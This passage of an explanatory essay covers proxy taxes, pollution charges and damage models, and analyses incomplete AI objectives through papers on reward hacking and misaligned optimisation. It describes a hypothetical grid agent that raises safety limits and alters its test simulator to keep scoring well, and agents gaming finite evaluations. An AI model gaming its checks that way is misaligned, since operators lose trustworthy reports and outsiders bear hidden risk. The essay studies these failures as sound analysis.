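where eⱼ is the error in the tax on product j and ∂xⱼ/∂tₖ is the change in sales of product j when the tax on product k rises by a dollar. If each dollar of tax lowers a model's sales by two stoves and buyers never switch between models, the loss is simply the sum of squared errors. It comes to $1,000 under the uniform tax and $500 under the coal tax. The coal tax thus achieves half of the gain that was possible over the uniform tax, which is what an R² of 0.5 indicates.

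The result rests on three assumptions. Each product's harm must not change with the tax. Sales must respond linearly to taxes over the relevant range. The errors in the tax must be unrelated both to how buyers respond to a product's own price and to how they switch between products. R² understates what the proxy tax achieves if close substitutes tend to have similar errors, and overstates it if they tend to have similar coal use.

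Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, which treat two cars with the same rating alike even if one model typically lasts much longer and so burns more petrol over its life. A regression of lifetime carbon dioxide emissions on the fuel-economy rating gave an R² of 0.29. The rating is a poor proxy mainly because it leaves out how far people drive each model before scrapping it. The rules also use a laboratory test from 1978, although regulators introduced a more accurate one in 2008. The old ratings predict the new ones with an R² above 0.97, so using the outdated test does little harm as long as the regulator corrects for its overstating fuel economy on average.

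These shares measure the gain over a uniform tax equal to the average harm, not over doing nothing. A fuel-economy rule with an R² of 0.29 might capture much more than 29% of the gain over no policy. Random error in the harm data also makes a proxy look worse than it is. If such error makes up a quarter of the variation in the estimated harms, R² comes out a quarter too low.

The method needs an estimate of harm for every product, so it helps when researchers can measure the harm but law, politics or cost prevents the government from charging for it. It doesn't help with a harm that nobody has measured, or account for manufacturers redesigning their products to reduce the proxy without reducing the harm. A tax on a proxy can also fail to reward people for reducing the harm. A tax on coal, for example, gives nobody a reason to fit a filter to the chimney. Baumol and Oates describe a similar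 weakness in a common index of water pollution, the amount of oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes. Some inorganic poisons never decompose, so they score zero, and a factory that pays according to the index can discharge them for free.

### Charging everyone for the total

When rain washes fertiliser off many fields into one river, a monitor downstream records only the total. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging each suspected polluter based on that total.

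Suppose ten farms drain into the river and each kilogram of nitrate does $6 of harm. If the farms split the cost of the harm equally, a farmer who keeps a kilogram out of the water saves only 60 cents, so he won't spend more than that to do it. Under Segerson's scheme, the authority sets a target for the total nitrate in the river, and each farm pays $6 for every kilogram above it. The farmer now saves the full $6 and has no incentive to leave the work to his neighbours. If the total is below the target, each farm receives $6 for every kilogram of the shortfall.

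The payments no longer match the harm. With 1,100 kilograms in the river, the harm above the target is $600, but the ten farms pay $6,000 between them. With 900 kilograms, the government pays $6,000 for an improvement worth $600. Segerson accepts the mismatch because it removes the incentive to free-ride, and offers an alternative, a fixed penalty that each farm pays whenever the river exceeds the target. If $50 spent on a strip of grass beside the water lowers the chance of exceeding the target by one percentage point, a penalty of $5,000 just makes the strip worth planting. A penalty requires no subsidies, but it can't reward a farmer who does more than his share. Segerson also considers combining the two so that the subsidies stay small.

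Weather affects the river too, so after heavy rain a careful farmer can owe thousands of dollars for pollution he didn't cause. Segerson assumes farmers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average bill, but a small farm might not survive one bad year. The scheme also relies on an equilibrium in which each farmer correctly guesses what the others will do.

In general, the authority needs estimates of each farm's costs and a model of how each farm's efforts change the river. The task is easier if every kilogram does the same harm, because the rate for every farm then equals that harm. But each farmer still has to work out how his grass strip affects a reading several miles downstream. In 1999 the USDA Economic Research Service's *Economics of Water Quality Protection* judged charges and other measures based on environmental performance "generally infeasible" for farm runoff,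 because emissions are hard to observe and because of the information producers would need.

A government might get some of the benefit of a charge by only threatening to impose it. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a voluntary programme backed by the threat of a tax on total pollution. Whether the cheapest set of clean-up measures is the only possible equilibrium depends on the tax's design and on whether the government can apply it retroactively.

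### Pricing one harm and not another

Correctly pricing one harm can make matters worse if another harm remains unpriced. Suppose a factory has to get rid of a load of waste. Burning it costs the owner $2 and does $10 of damage through the air. Dumping it in the river costs him $4 and does $15 of damage to the water. He burns it, which is also the better option for society, at a total cost of $12 rather than $19.

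The government then taxes air damage at exactly $10 but doesn't tax damage to the river, perhaps because nobody has valued the fish. Burning now costs the owner $12 and dumping still costs $4, so he dumps the waste, and the cost to society rises from $12 to $19. If the government taxed both kinds of damage, burning would cost him $12 and dumping $19, so he would keep burning. The owner's program would also choose dumping if he cared about both harms but included only the air damage in its objective.

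In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in their general theory of the second best that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may not be an improvement. Stiglitz (2019) argues that real economies are always in this position, and that a naive step "seemingly closer to first best" may lower welfare.

A government can still do good by pricing some harms before it can price them all. If the river damage were $5 instead of $15, the air tax would lower the cost to society from $12 to $9. The regulator needs to know where the waste will go and roughly how harmful it is there. Suppose also that the owner could recycle the load for $8 and do no damage. No tax on air alone would make him recycle, because dumping in the river is cheaper. A subsidy of more than $6 for recycling would, and the government wouldn't have to measure what goes into the river.

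### Losses that nobody can undo

Adjusting a charge by trial and error works if mistakes are temporary. A town that set its smoke charge too low can raise it and have cleaner air next year, but a higher charge won't restore an extinct species or a drained marsh. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a loss is permanent and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

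Suppose a company would gain $100,000 by draining a marsh today, or $90,000 by draining it next year. The marsh is worth either $20,000 or $160,000 to other people, with equal probability, and a survey will reveal which within the year. Its average value is $90,000, so draining it now gives an expected net gain of $10,000. If the company waits, it can drain the marsh only if the lower value is correct, for a net gain of $70,000, and otherwise leave it alone, for a net gain of zero. The expected net gain from waiting is therefore $35,000, so waiting is better.

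Draining the marsh today destroys habitat worth $90,000 on average and an option worth $35,000. The charge for draining it now should therefore be $125,000, which is more than the company would gain. If a regulator charged only the average damage, $90,000 in both years, the company would drain the marsh immediately. This result depends on the damage being permanent, but not on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages. If the company could restore the marsh next year at no cost, it could drain it now and restore it if the survey showed that draining was a mistake.

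Waiting has this value only if someone will learn something in the meantime. Without the survey, the company would lose $10,000 by waiting and know no more than before. The argument can also support acting early, because delay sometimes causes the permanent loss, as when a poison accumulates in a lake bed while officials wait for more data. The calculation covers only the possibilities somebody has listed. If nobody suspects that the river's fish spawn in the marsh, the surveyors may not look for them, and the $35,000 leaves out the value of finding out.

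## Theory: machines that optimise an incomplete objective

Economists studied incomplete objectives in people before anyone studied them in machines. An employer who pays for the work he can measure tends to get less of the work he can't. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that such an employer may do best to weaken the reward for the measured work, even if he could easily strengthen it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, retell Holmström and Milgrom's example of a schoolteacher. If her pay depends on test scores, she spends more time on test practice and less on things the tests miss, such as creative problem solving, so the school may do better to pay her a fixed salary.

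In an invented example, the teacher has 100 hours to divide between the two kinds of lesson, and x hours of either produce √x units of learning. On a fixed salary, a conscientious teacher gives each 50 hours, and the pupils gain 14.1 units. The school then adds a bonus that makes a unit of test learning worth twice as much to her as a unit of problem solving. She moves to 80 hours and 20 hours, and the pupils gain 13.4 units. If the bonus makes test learning worth ten times as much, she spends 99 hours on tests and the pupils gain only 10.9 units. A bonus might also make her work longer, and the smaller one raises total learning if she works more than about 11 extra hours.

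The fixed salary works because this teacher cares about problem solving even when nobody pays her for it. A program has no such motive unless somebody builds one in, and a constant reward gives it equal reward for every action. Weakening the measured reward therefore helps only if the machine has some other incentive to do the unmeasured task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward a quick arrival but can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less than they could.

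### The reward function as an incomplete contract

A complete contract would state what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody manages to write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap to settle later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each of these reasons in the design of reward functions, the formulas that score a machine's behaviour. Designers overlook circumstances and economise on engineering, some goals are beyond any known training method, and a team may plan to revise the reward after a first release. They conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

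LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes explicit a limit of the comparison. A human worker already has goals of his own, which a contract has to reconcile with the employer's, whereas a machine gets its objective from whoever programs it. A conflict can therefore arise simply because nobody can write the objective down completely and correctly.

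Human contracts work fairly well because laws and customs fill their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a well-known example from AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It learned the task in an empty room, and now a vase stands in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box walks round it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she breaks it, and she reads an unwritten term about breakages into the contract.

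Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that against the reward. They don't think designers could list the norms in advance, because the right answer changes with the circumstances. For example, breaking a vase while moving boxes is acceptable if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but not if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

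This would probably help with vases, but it would help less with many externalities. A community condemns only the harms that it knows about and considers wrong. People who have always lived with smoke may see nothing wrong with a smoking chimney, and a community has no custom of protecting a spawning ground that nobody has discovered.

### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and one person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute uses up resources that could have raised another. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

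The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually and never breaks the constraint. In the long run, it brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value, or raises it without limit if there is none. The person knows nothing else about the path the robot will take.

Under Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

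Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. Because the limit applies to squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the resource. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13.

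Diversity is costly to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only A + B. The paper gives no numerical starting point. We calculated the table below ourselves, starting at (1, 1, 7, 7) and adding a floor of zero. The system raises A and B together, lowers C and D together and wastes nothing.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
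| 1.00 | 7.00 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

During the first half of the process, optimising the incomplete objective raises true utility because it trades diversity and wellbeing, which are plentiful at the start, for revenue and engagement, which are scarce. Utility peaks at 20, when all four are equal, and then falls below its starting value. The trade-off is worst at the last step, where the proxy gains 0.14 and the omitted attributes lose 2. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would have seen the proxy and true utility rise together.

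### How bad it can get

The loss in this example is modest because wellbeing cannot fall below zero. Without that floor, the constraint would no longer fit the model, because it squares wellbeing, so pushing wellbeing below zero would use resources instead of freeing them. Theorem 2 concerns worlds in which an omitted attribute can keep falling.

Suppose that for every level of utility u, however low, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, a push far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that full optimisation brings utility down to u or below. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could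 optimise fully while utility keeps returning to at least u.

The proof of the first part uses the fact that a compact set contains a state where the proxy is highest. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute to raise a measured one, which increases the proxy, provided the floor is low enough. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the set, where utility is below u.

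A world with two attributes, m (measured) and h (omitted), illustrates this. Utility is m + h, and the constraint is eᵐ + eʰ ≤ 2. Both attributes start at zero, so utility does too. A robot that maximises m can never raise it above ln 2, or about 0.69, but it gets closer by lowering h. Utility ends at about −9.3 if the floor for h is −10 and at about −99.3 if the floor is −100, so the loss grows without limit as the floor drops.

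If the constraint is instead m + h ≤ 0, the danger disappears. A robot that wastes nothing can still drive h to its floor, but each unit of h it gives up adds a full unit of m, so utility stays at zero. The theorem depends on trades that get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, the extra utility from one more unit divided by the extra resources that unit takes. Compactness is guaranteed under one set of conditions: each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and the constraint are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and another unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

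The theorem's assumption of diminishing returns is easy to accept, since they are common. The assumption of a low floor is more doubtful. Some losses do have a natural limit, such as the complete loss of a marsh. But "low" in the theorem is relative to what people care about, and they might value the marsh very highly.

### Holding the rest still, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, both of which assume that utility has diminishing returns (U is concave) and that marginal resource costs rise (C is convex). One is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy omits. Those attributes then stay at their starting levels, and if the proxy values the measured attributes correctly at those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

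In the recommender example, this rule prevents the harm but also all of the benefit. With C and D fixed at 7, the squares of A and B can add up to only 2, so A = B = 1 is already the best the system can do. Utility stays at 16 when it could have been 20. Freezing an attribute caps its loss, and the cap has a shadow price, which is how much the proxy would gain per unit of the attribute given up. For diversity, that price starts at 7, although people value diversity and the proxy equally. The freeze is right only when the price has fallen to 1, which happens when all four attributes equal 5.

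The robot must also know which attributes to leave unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers have instead tried penalising changes to the surroundings in general. The results appear with the experiments on artificial agents.

The other remedy is to revise the objective often. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because a malicious or careless robot could destroy much wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue before the first inspection. Against the worst possible robot, the best policy is to switch it off immediately.

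Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which may trade omitted attributes for measured ones but never wastes them. They also limit how fast it can change the world between inspections. Under those assumptions, small steps always raise utility if the person puts the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. These are the attributes where a little of the resource does the most good. In the example, A and B are the most sensitive at the start. Their sensitivity falls as they grow, and at (5, 5, 5, 5) all four attributes are equally sensitive. The person stops the robot there, which is the best possible state.

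Stopping there is luck, because neither remedy alone guarantees the best outcome in general. Combining them does guarantee it, with the person rewarding only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the robot holding the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the robot first trades diversity for revenue and reaches (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. It then trades wellbeing for engagement quality and reaches a utility of 20.

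These results assume that the person knows enough to choose the right proxy at each inspection. That requires comparing the sensitivity of all four attributes, including the wellbeing that was too hard to measure in the first place. The model limits how many attributes an objective can contain at once, but not what the person can observe. Revising the objective therefore helps when it can't include every relevant attribute at once, but it helps much less when nobody measures the harm. It also doesn't help if the damage is permanent, as when a machine has drained the marsh before the first inspection.

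### A penalty as a tax

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who is harmed also writes the objective. With an externality, the harm falls on someone else, which is the gap between direct and social alignment. The theorems still describe what happens to outsiders if U stands for everyone's welfare. But revising the objective becomes a weaker remedy, because it relies on a person who wants U to rise.

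The most direct way to protect outsiders is to subtract the harm from the machine's reward. Let R(a) be the reward for an action a and h(a) the physical harm it does, such as tons of smoke. The machine then maximises

R(a) − λh(a).

If the machine can vary a smoothly, it stops where R′(a) = λh′(a). The best a for society satisfies R′(a) = D′(h)h′(a), where D is the damage from the harm h. If R measures the private benefit correctly, the two conditions coincide when λ equals the marginal damage D′ at the socially best level of harm, which is the formula for a Pigouvian tax. For the factory with a private benefit of 120q − q² and damage of q²/2, this again gives $40 per ton.

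An engineer who sets λ therefore has to measure everything a regulator must measure to set a tax, and mistakes cause the same losses. An engineer who subtracted the whole damage schedule from the objective would again not need to know the best output in advance.

The engineer may need one fact that the tax authority doesn't. A firm's profits are already in dollars, but a robot may earn one point per box, so somebody has to decide how many boxes the vase is worth before writing a penalty for breaking it.

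A government sets a tax and the owner has to pay it, but the designer or operator chooses the penalty weight λ and can later lower it. An owner who pays no tax on the harm gains from lowering λ, and only a rule or his own conscience stops him.

A penalty also transfers no money. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a paper on how to give AI agents good incentives, uses the fact that raising an agent's reward need not cost anybody anything. The same is true of lowering it. At 40 tons, an owner whose program carries a penalty keeps the $1,600 that a taxed owner would pay the treasury. The neighbours suffer the remaining $800 of harm either way, but the penalty raises no revenue that could compensate them.

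This affects whether the owner runs the factory at all. Suppose the site costs $2,600 a year to rent. At its best output, the factory produces a benefit of $3,200 and harm of $800, so after rent society would be $200 better off without it. An owner who pays the tax would close it. The owner with the penalised program still makes $600 and stays open. The penalty corrects how much the machine produces, but it doesn't correct the owner's decision to install the machine, because the owner doesn't pay for the harm.

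A penalty of $80 per ton, twice the right rate, would do no better than no penalty. A designer may be tempted to choose a very large λ to be safe, since nobody pays the penalty.

### An evaluation that covers only part of the work

Two papers from 2026 make broader claims about incomplete objectives. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning to AI agents. An agent divides a limited budget of effort among N qualities of its work, and an evaluation covers only K of them. Part of its behaviour, a share p, responds to the evaluation. The rest follows the designer's true goals, which training has instilled. If quality i is worth wᵢ to the designer and earns a reward rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were

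- p·rᵢ + (1 − p)·wᵢ when the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − p)·wᵢ when it doesn't.

The paper proves that when p is above zero, the agent puts less effort into the unevaluated qualities than the designer would like, or at best the same amount. The proof requires diminishing returns to effort. The result holds for any training method, and in this sense Wang and Huang call reward hacking, the pursuit of a high score at the expense of the real goal, inevitable.

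The distortion is inevitable, but it can be small. When two qualities are equally valuable but only one is evaluated, with rᵢ = wᵢ and p = 0.5, the agent faces the same problem as the teacher with the smaller bonus. It spends 80% of its effort on the evaluated quality and loses about 5% of the possible value. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 0.1%. Small distortions do little harm here for the same reason that slightly wrong taxes do.

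Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting, before release, which qualities an agent will overdo. The index is the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than the designer would and accurate ones less, the index is higher for pleasantness, which predicts flattery. The index is useful for ranking equally valuable qualities. But the paper also claims that an agent neglects an evaluated quality whenever the quality's reward is below its true worth. This is false, because neglect depends on how the reward compares with the alternatives. If the reward in the two-quality example falls to nine-tenths of the true worth, the agent still puts 78% of its effort into the evaluated quality instead of 50%, because the unevaluated quality has an even lower weight.

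Wang and Huang's boldest claim is a sensible warning about test budgets for agents that use software tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool could cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. Wang and Huang show that the share of qualities checked tends to zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

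They then conclude that the distortion keeps growing, but their proof relies on distortion rising with the share of unevaluated qualities, which their first result doesn't establish. In their model, distortion can fall as that share rises. If there are 100 equally valuable qualities and only one is evaluated, with p still at one half and the reward for that quality unchanged, the loss is only 0.5%, compared with 5% when there were two qualities. A reward for one quality in a hundred can't divert much effort from the other 99 when the agent's own objective already includes doing them well.

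When p is 0.99, the trend reverses, and the loss rises from 29% with two qualities to 80% with a hundred. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how much of the designer's goals the agent has learned. The model assumes that the agent has learned them in the right proportions, which is optimistic for a harm that the designers themselves overlooked.

### How much a safe objective must contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that score only outcomes and stay fixed after the designer writes them. In their example, a software agent runs an electricity grid and earns rewards for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent raises the limits and alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. Its score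 improves while the risk of a huge blackout grows.

A designer can forbid this trick once somebody has thought of it. The paper's question is how much information an objective would need in order to rule out all such tricks in advance. Its answer is a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))].

Here v is the level of true reward below which Marklund and colleagues call the result catastrophic. The term e is roughly the true reward a highly capable agent would achieve by pursuing an objective chosen without any knowledge of what people want (the average plus half a standard deviation). Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The bound is large when arbitrary goals lead to very bad results and when no single outcome is likely to be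 attainable. In the second case the objective has to rank many outcomes correctly, because the designer can't know which ones the agent will be able to reach.

In the technical sense used here, a result can count as "catastrophic" if it is merely worse than not using the agent. The threshold v can be as high as the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as the policy of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. For the grid, that is about the value of leaving the present human managers in charge.

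The size of the bound depends on the inputs. If v is 0.5, e is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer must list millions or billions of outcomes. But their own analysis counts the information needed to pick out a safe outcome rather than describe it in full. That information reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare among all possible ones. They could be that rare in a world made of raw data logs, most of which would be noise, but the paper doesn't show this.

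The result depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable. The other is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, so a designer who explains that a blackout on Monday is bad has said nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that grouping may not help much, because if similar outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable together, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. That seems wrong for many purposes, since a capable agent can probably find some way to keep a grid running safely even if it can't produce any particular sequence of meter readings. If it could reach a given safe group half the time, the bound in the example would drop to about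 5 bits.

The theorem is therefore a reason to be cautious about very capable agents with fixed goals in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't prove that a safe fixed objective is unattainable.

The paper also proves that a limited agent can do better than an unlimited one. However little information the objective contains, some combination of objective and degree of restraint beats the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof does not show how to find the right degree of restraint. In the recommender example, utility likewise rises from 16 at the start to 20 halfway, then falls to 14.1 at the end.

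A common safeguard penalises an agent for departing from trusted behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the trusted behaviour is only a prediction of what people would do. In a new situation the predictor can't rule out much, so the agent can depart a long way from what people would really do without incurring a large penalty. Marklund and colleagues prefer objectives that the designer keeps updating, an approach that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis also supports.

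### When an omitted attribute comes to no harm

A factory program with no penalty for smoke does not necessarily emit as much as possible. If the owner's private benefit from q tons of smoke is 120q − q², the program stops at 60 tons because emitting more would not benefit the owner. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot drives every omitted attribute to its minimum because using up that attribute always lets it increase one that the objective rewards. The result depends more on this assumption than on the mathematics of compact sets. The assumption fits land, water, attention and time, which have competing uses, better than it fits a by-product like smoke.

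An omitted attribute can even improve if it rises with a measured one. The farmer whose trees lower the salinity of his neighbours' soil helps them without meaning to, and a program that maximised his timber income would help them too. In the recommender example, suppose that the community's wellbeing always equals the quality of engagement, and that revenue, engagement quality and wellbeing all start at 1. Maximising A + B then raises wellbeing to 4.1, although the objective omits it. That is below the best level of 5, just as the farmer plants too few trees. Diversity, which has no such link to a measured attribute, falls to zero as before.

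Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, since effort spent on careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, but they say some neglect remains unless the link is perfect.

The link between the measure and the goal must also hold once the measure is optimised. Pupils who score well on tests may be good at solving problems as long as their teachers have no special reason to drill them. Once pay depends on scores, a teacher looks for the easiest way to raise them, and drilling may do so without improving anything else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a similar case from the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in which a garage rewards mechanics for each completed repair and they mislead customers about what needs repairing. Past records from a garage with salaried mechanics could have shown that repairs and real faults went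 together, but not that this would change when mechanics were rewarded for each repair. To check whether the link still holds, the owner would have to take a few of the repaired cars to another mechanic, and so measure what the reward leaves out.

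## Damage models: putting a price on pollution

A tax on smoke and a penalty in a program's objective both require a monetary value for marginal damage. For air pollution, economists calculate this with a damage model, which traces an extra tonne of pollution from the chimney to the people it harms and puts a price on that harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent decades refining such models, but in 2025 and 2026 it largely stopped using them to put dollar values on the harm.

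### A tonne of fine particles

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Suppose a source near the ground releases one tonne of them over a year. According to estimates that Humbert and colleagues compiled in 2011, people would inhale a total of about 44 grams if the source were in a city, 3.8 grams if it were in the countryside and 0.1 grams if it were in a remote area.

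A person breathes about 13 cubic metres of air a day, or 4,745 a year. If a population inhales 44 grams of pollution in total, that is equivalent to about 9,270 people breathing one extra microgram per cubic metre for a year. Long-running studies of American adults, such as Krewski et al. (2009), find death rates about 6% higher where the air holds 10 micrograms more per cubic metre, or 0.6% per microgram. About 9 in 1,000 Americans die each year, so an extra microgram adds roughly 5.4 deaths per 100,000 people, or half a death among 9,270.

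The value of a statistical life converts this into dollars. It is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of the cut. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) stress in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that this is not the value of a human life. If people will pay $10 on average to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is $1 million, because 100,000 of them would together pay that much to prevent one expected death. Economists infer the value from surveys and from the choices people make about dangerous jobs, safer cars and bicycle helmets. EPA's figure was roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). That corresponds to about $117 for the same 1 in 100,000 cut in risk.

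| Per tonne emitted near the ground | City | Countryside | Remote plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles inhaled | 44 g | 3.8 g | 0.1 g |
| People breathing 1 microgram more for a year | 9,270 | 800 | 21 |
| Expected deaths | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.0011 |
| Damage | $5.9 million | $510,000 | $13,000 |

The same tonne does about 440 times as much damage in the city as on the plain. The city figures are for a densely populated place, and a tall chimney there would do less harm than a source at street level. But adjusting for such differences would still leave the two ends of the table far apart.

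In *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (2009), Nicholas Muller and Robert Mendelsohn estimated pollution damage by source for the United States. They ran a model of the country's air with its existing emissions, added one ton at a single source, ran the model again and recorded the change in total damage. They repeated this for thousands of sources and several pollutants. A ton of fine particles from the most harmful sources did more than a hundred times the damage of a ton from the least harmful. Their dollar figures were far below those in the table, partly because they put a lower value on many of the deaths.

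They concluded that trading sulphur dioxide permits one for one, as American power stations did regardless of location, could increase total harm without increasing total tonnage. A plant upwind of a city could buy a permit from a plant upwind of almost nobody. A computer program with a flat penalty per tonne has the same fault. If it runs one power station in a city and another on an almost empty plain, it will move production to the city to save a dollar of fuel.

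Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Instruments measure the pollution leaving a large chimney and the pollution in the air at a monitoring station, but they can't distinguish one chimney's particles from another's, so the spread from a single source has to be modelled. The 6% is a measured difference between groups of people. Treating it as an effect of the particles, and applying it in proportion to very small changes, requires further argument, though Hubbell and Krupnick report that expert panels have consistently accepted both steps. The $11.7 million is also based on observed choices, but applying the same figure to a child and an eighty-year-old, or to people who would pay very different amounts because some are poor, is a value judgement.

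The table counts only deaths. EPA's own models also counted illnesses and lost days of work, but they left out much else. Acid rain damages lakes and forests, and coal plants also emit lead, cadmium and arsenic. Great Lakes Now notes that EPA often acknowledged it could not put a dollar value on every health benefit.

### A tonne of carbon dioxide

The social cost of carbon is the marginal damage of one tonne of carbon dioxide, added up over all the years in which it does harm. The damage doesn't depend on where the gas is emitted, but time matters because most of the harm falls on people who aren't born yet.

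A modeller projects the world's economy and climate twice, once with an extra tonne of emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each trillion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so a single tonne warms it by 0.45 trillionths of a degree, and that warming lasts for centuries. A damage function then turns temperature into lost income. Take a simple one, close to the formula in older versions of the economist William Nordhaus's model, in which the world loses

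0.25% × T²

of its output when it is T degrees warmer. At 2°C the loss is 1%. Around that point, further warming costs output at a rate of 1% per degree, which is $1 trillion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. The extra tonne therefore costs 45 cents a year.

Suppose this cost grows by 1% a year along with the economy. The total value today of all the yearly costs depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the modeller marks down future damage. At a discount rate of r, the total is $0.45/(r − 0.01).

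| Discount rate | Present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Social cost in the simple model | EPA's 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 | $90 | $340 |
| 2% | $138 | $45 | $190 |
| 2.5% | $85 | $30 | $120 |

The $190 figure was EPA's central estimate in 2023 for a tonne emitted in 2020. EPA's models are far more detailed than the simple model and give higher damages, but the discount rate has nearly the same effect in both. Lowering it by one percentage point multiplies the simple model's estimate by three and EPA's by 2.8. At 7%, which American agencies long used as one of their standard rates, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $1 today.

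Economists commonly calculate the discount rate as r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth of income per person, η is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and ρ is the rate at which welfare is discounted merely because it comes later. For its central case, EPA set ρ at 0.2% and η at 1.24, so income growth of 1.5% a year gives a rate of about 2%. Growth is a forecast, but the value of ρ is an ethical judgement about how much future people count. The value of η is partly an ethical judgement too, because it also determines how much more a loss to the poor counts than the same loss to the rich. Other economists use the interest rate on safe government bonds. That rate can be observed, but it reflects how people trade off their own money over time, and applying it to harm to other people in the future is a further judgement.

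### How far the estimates spread

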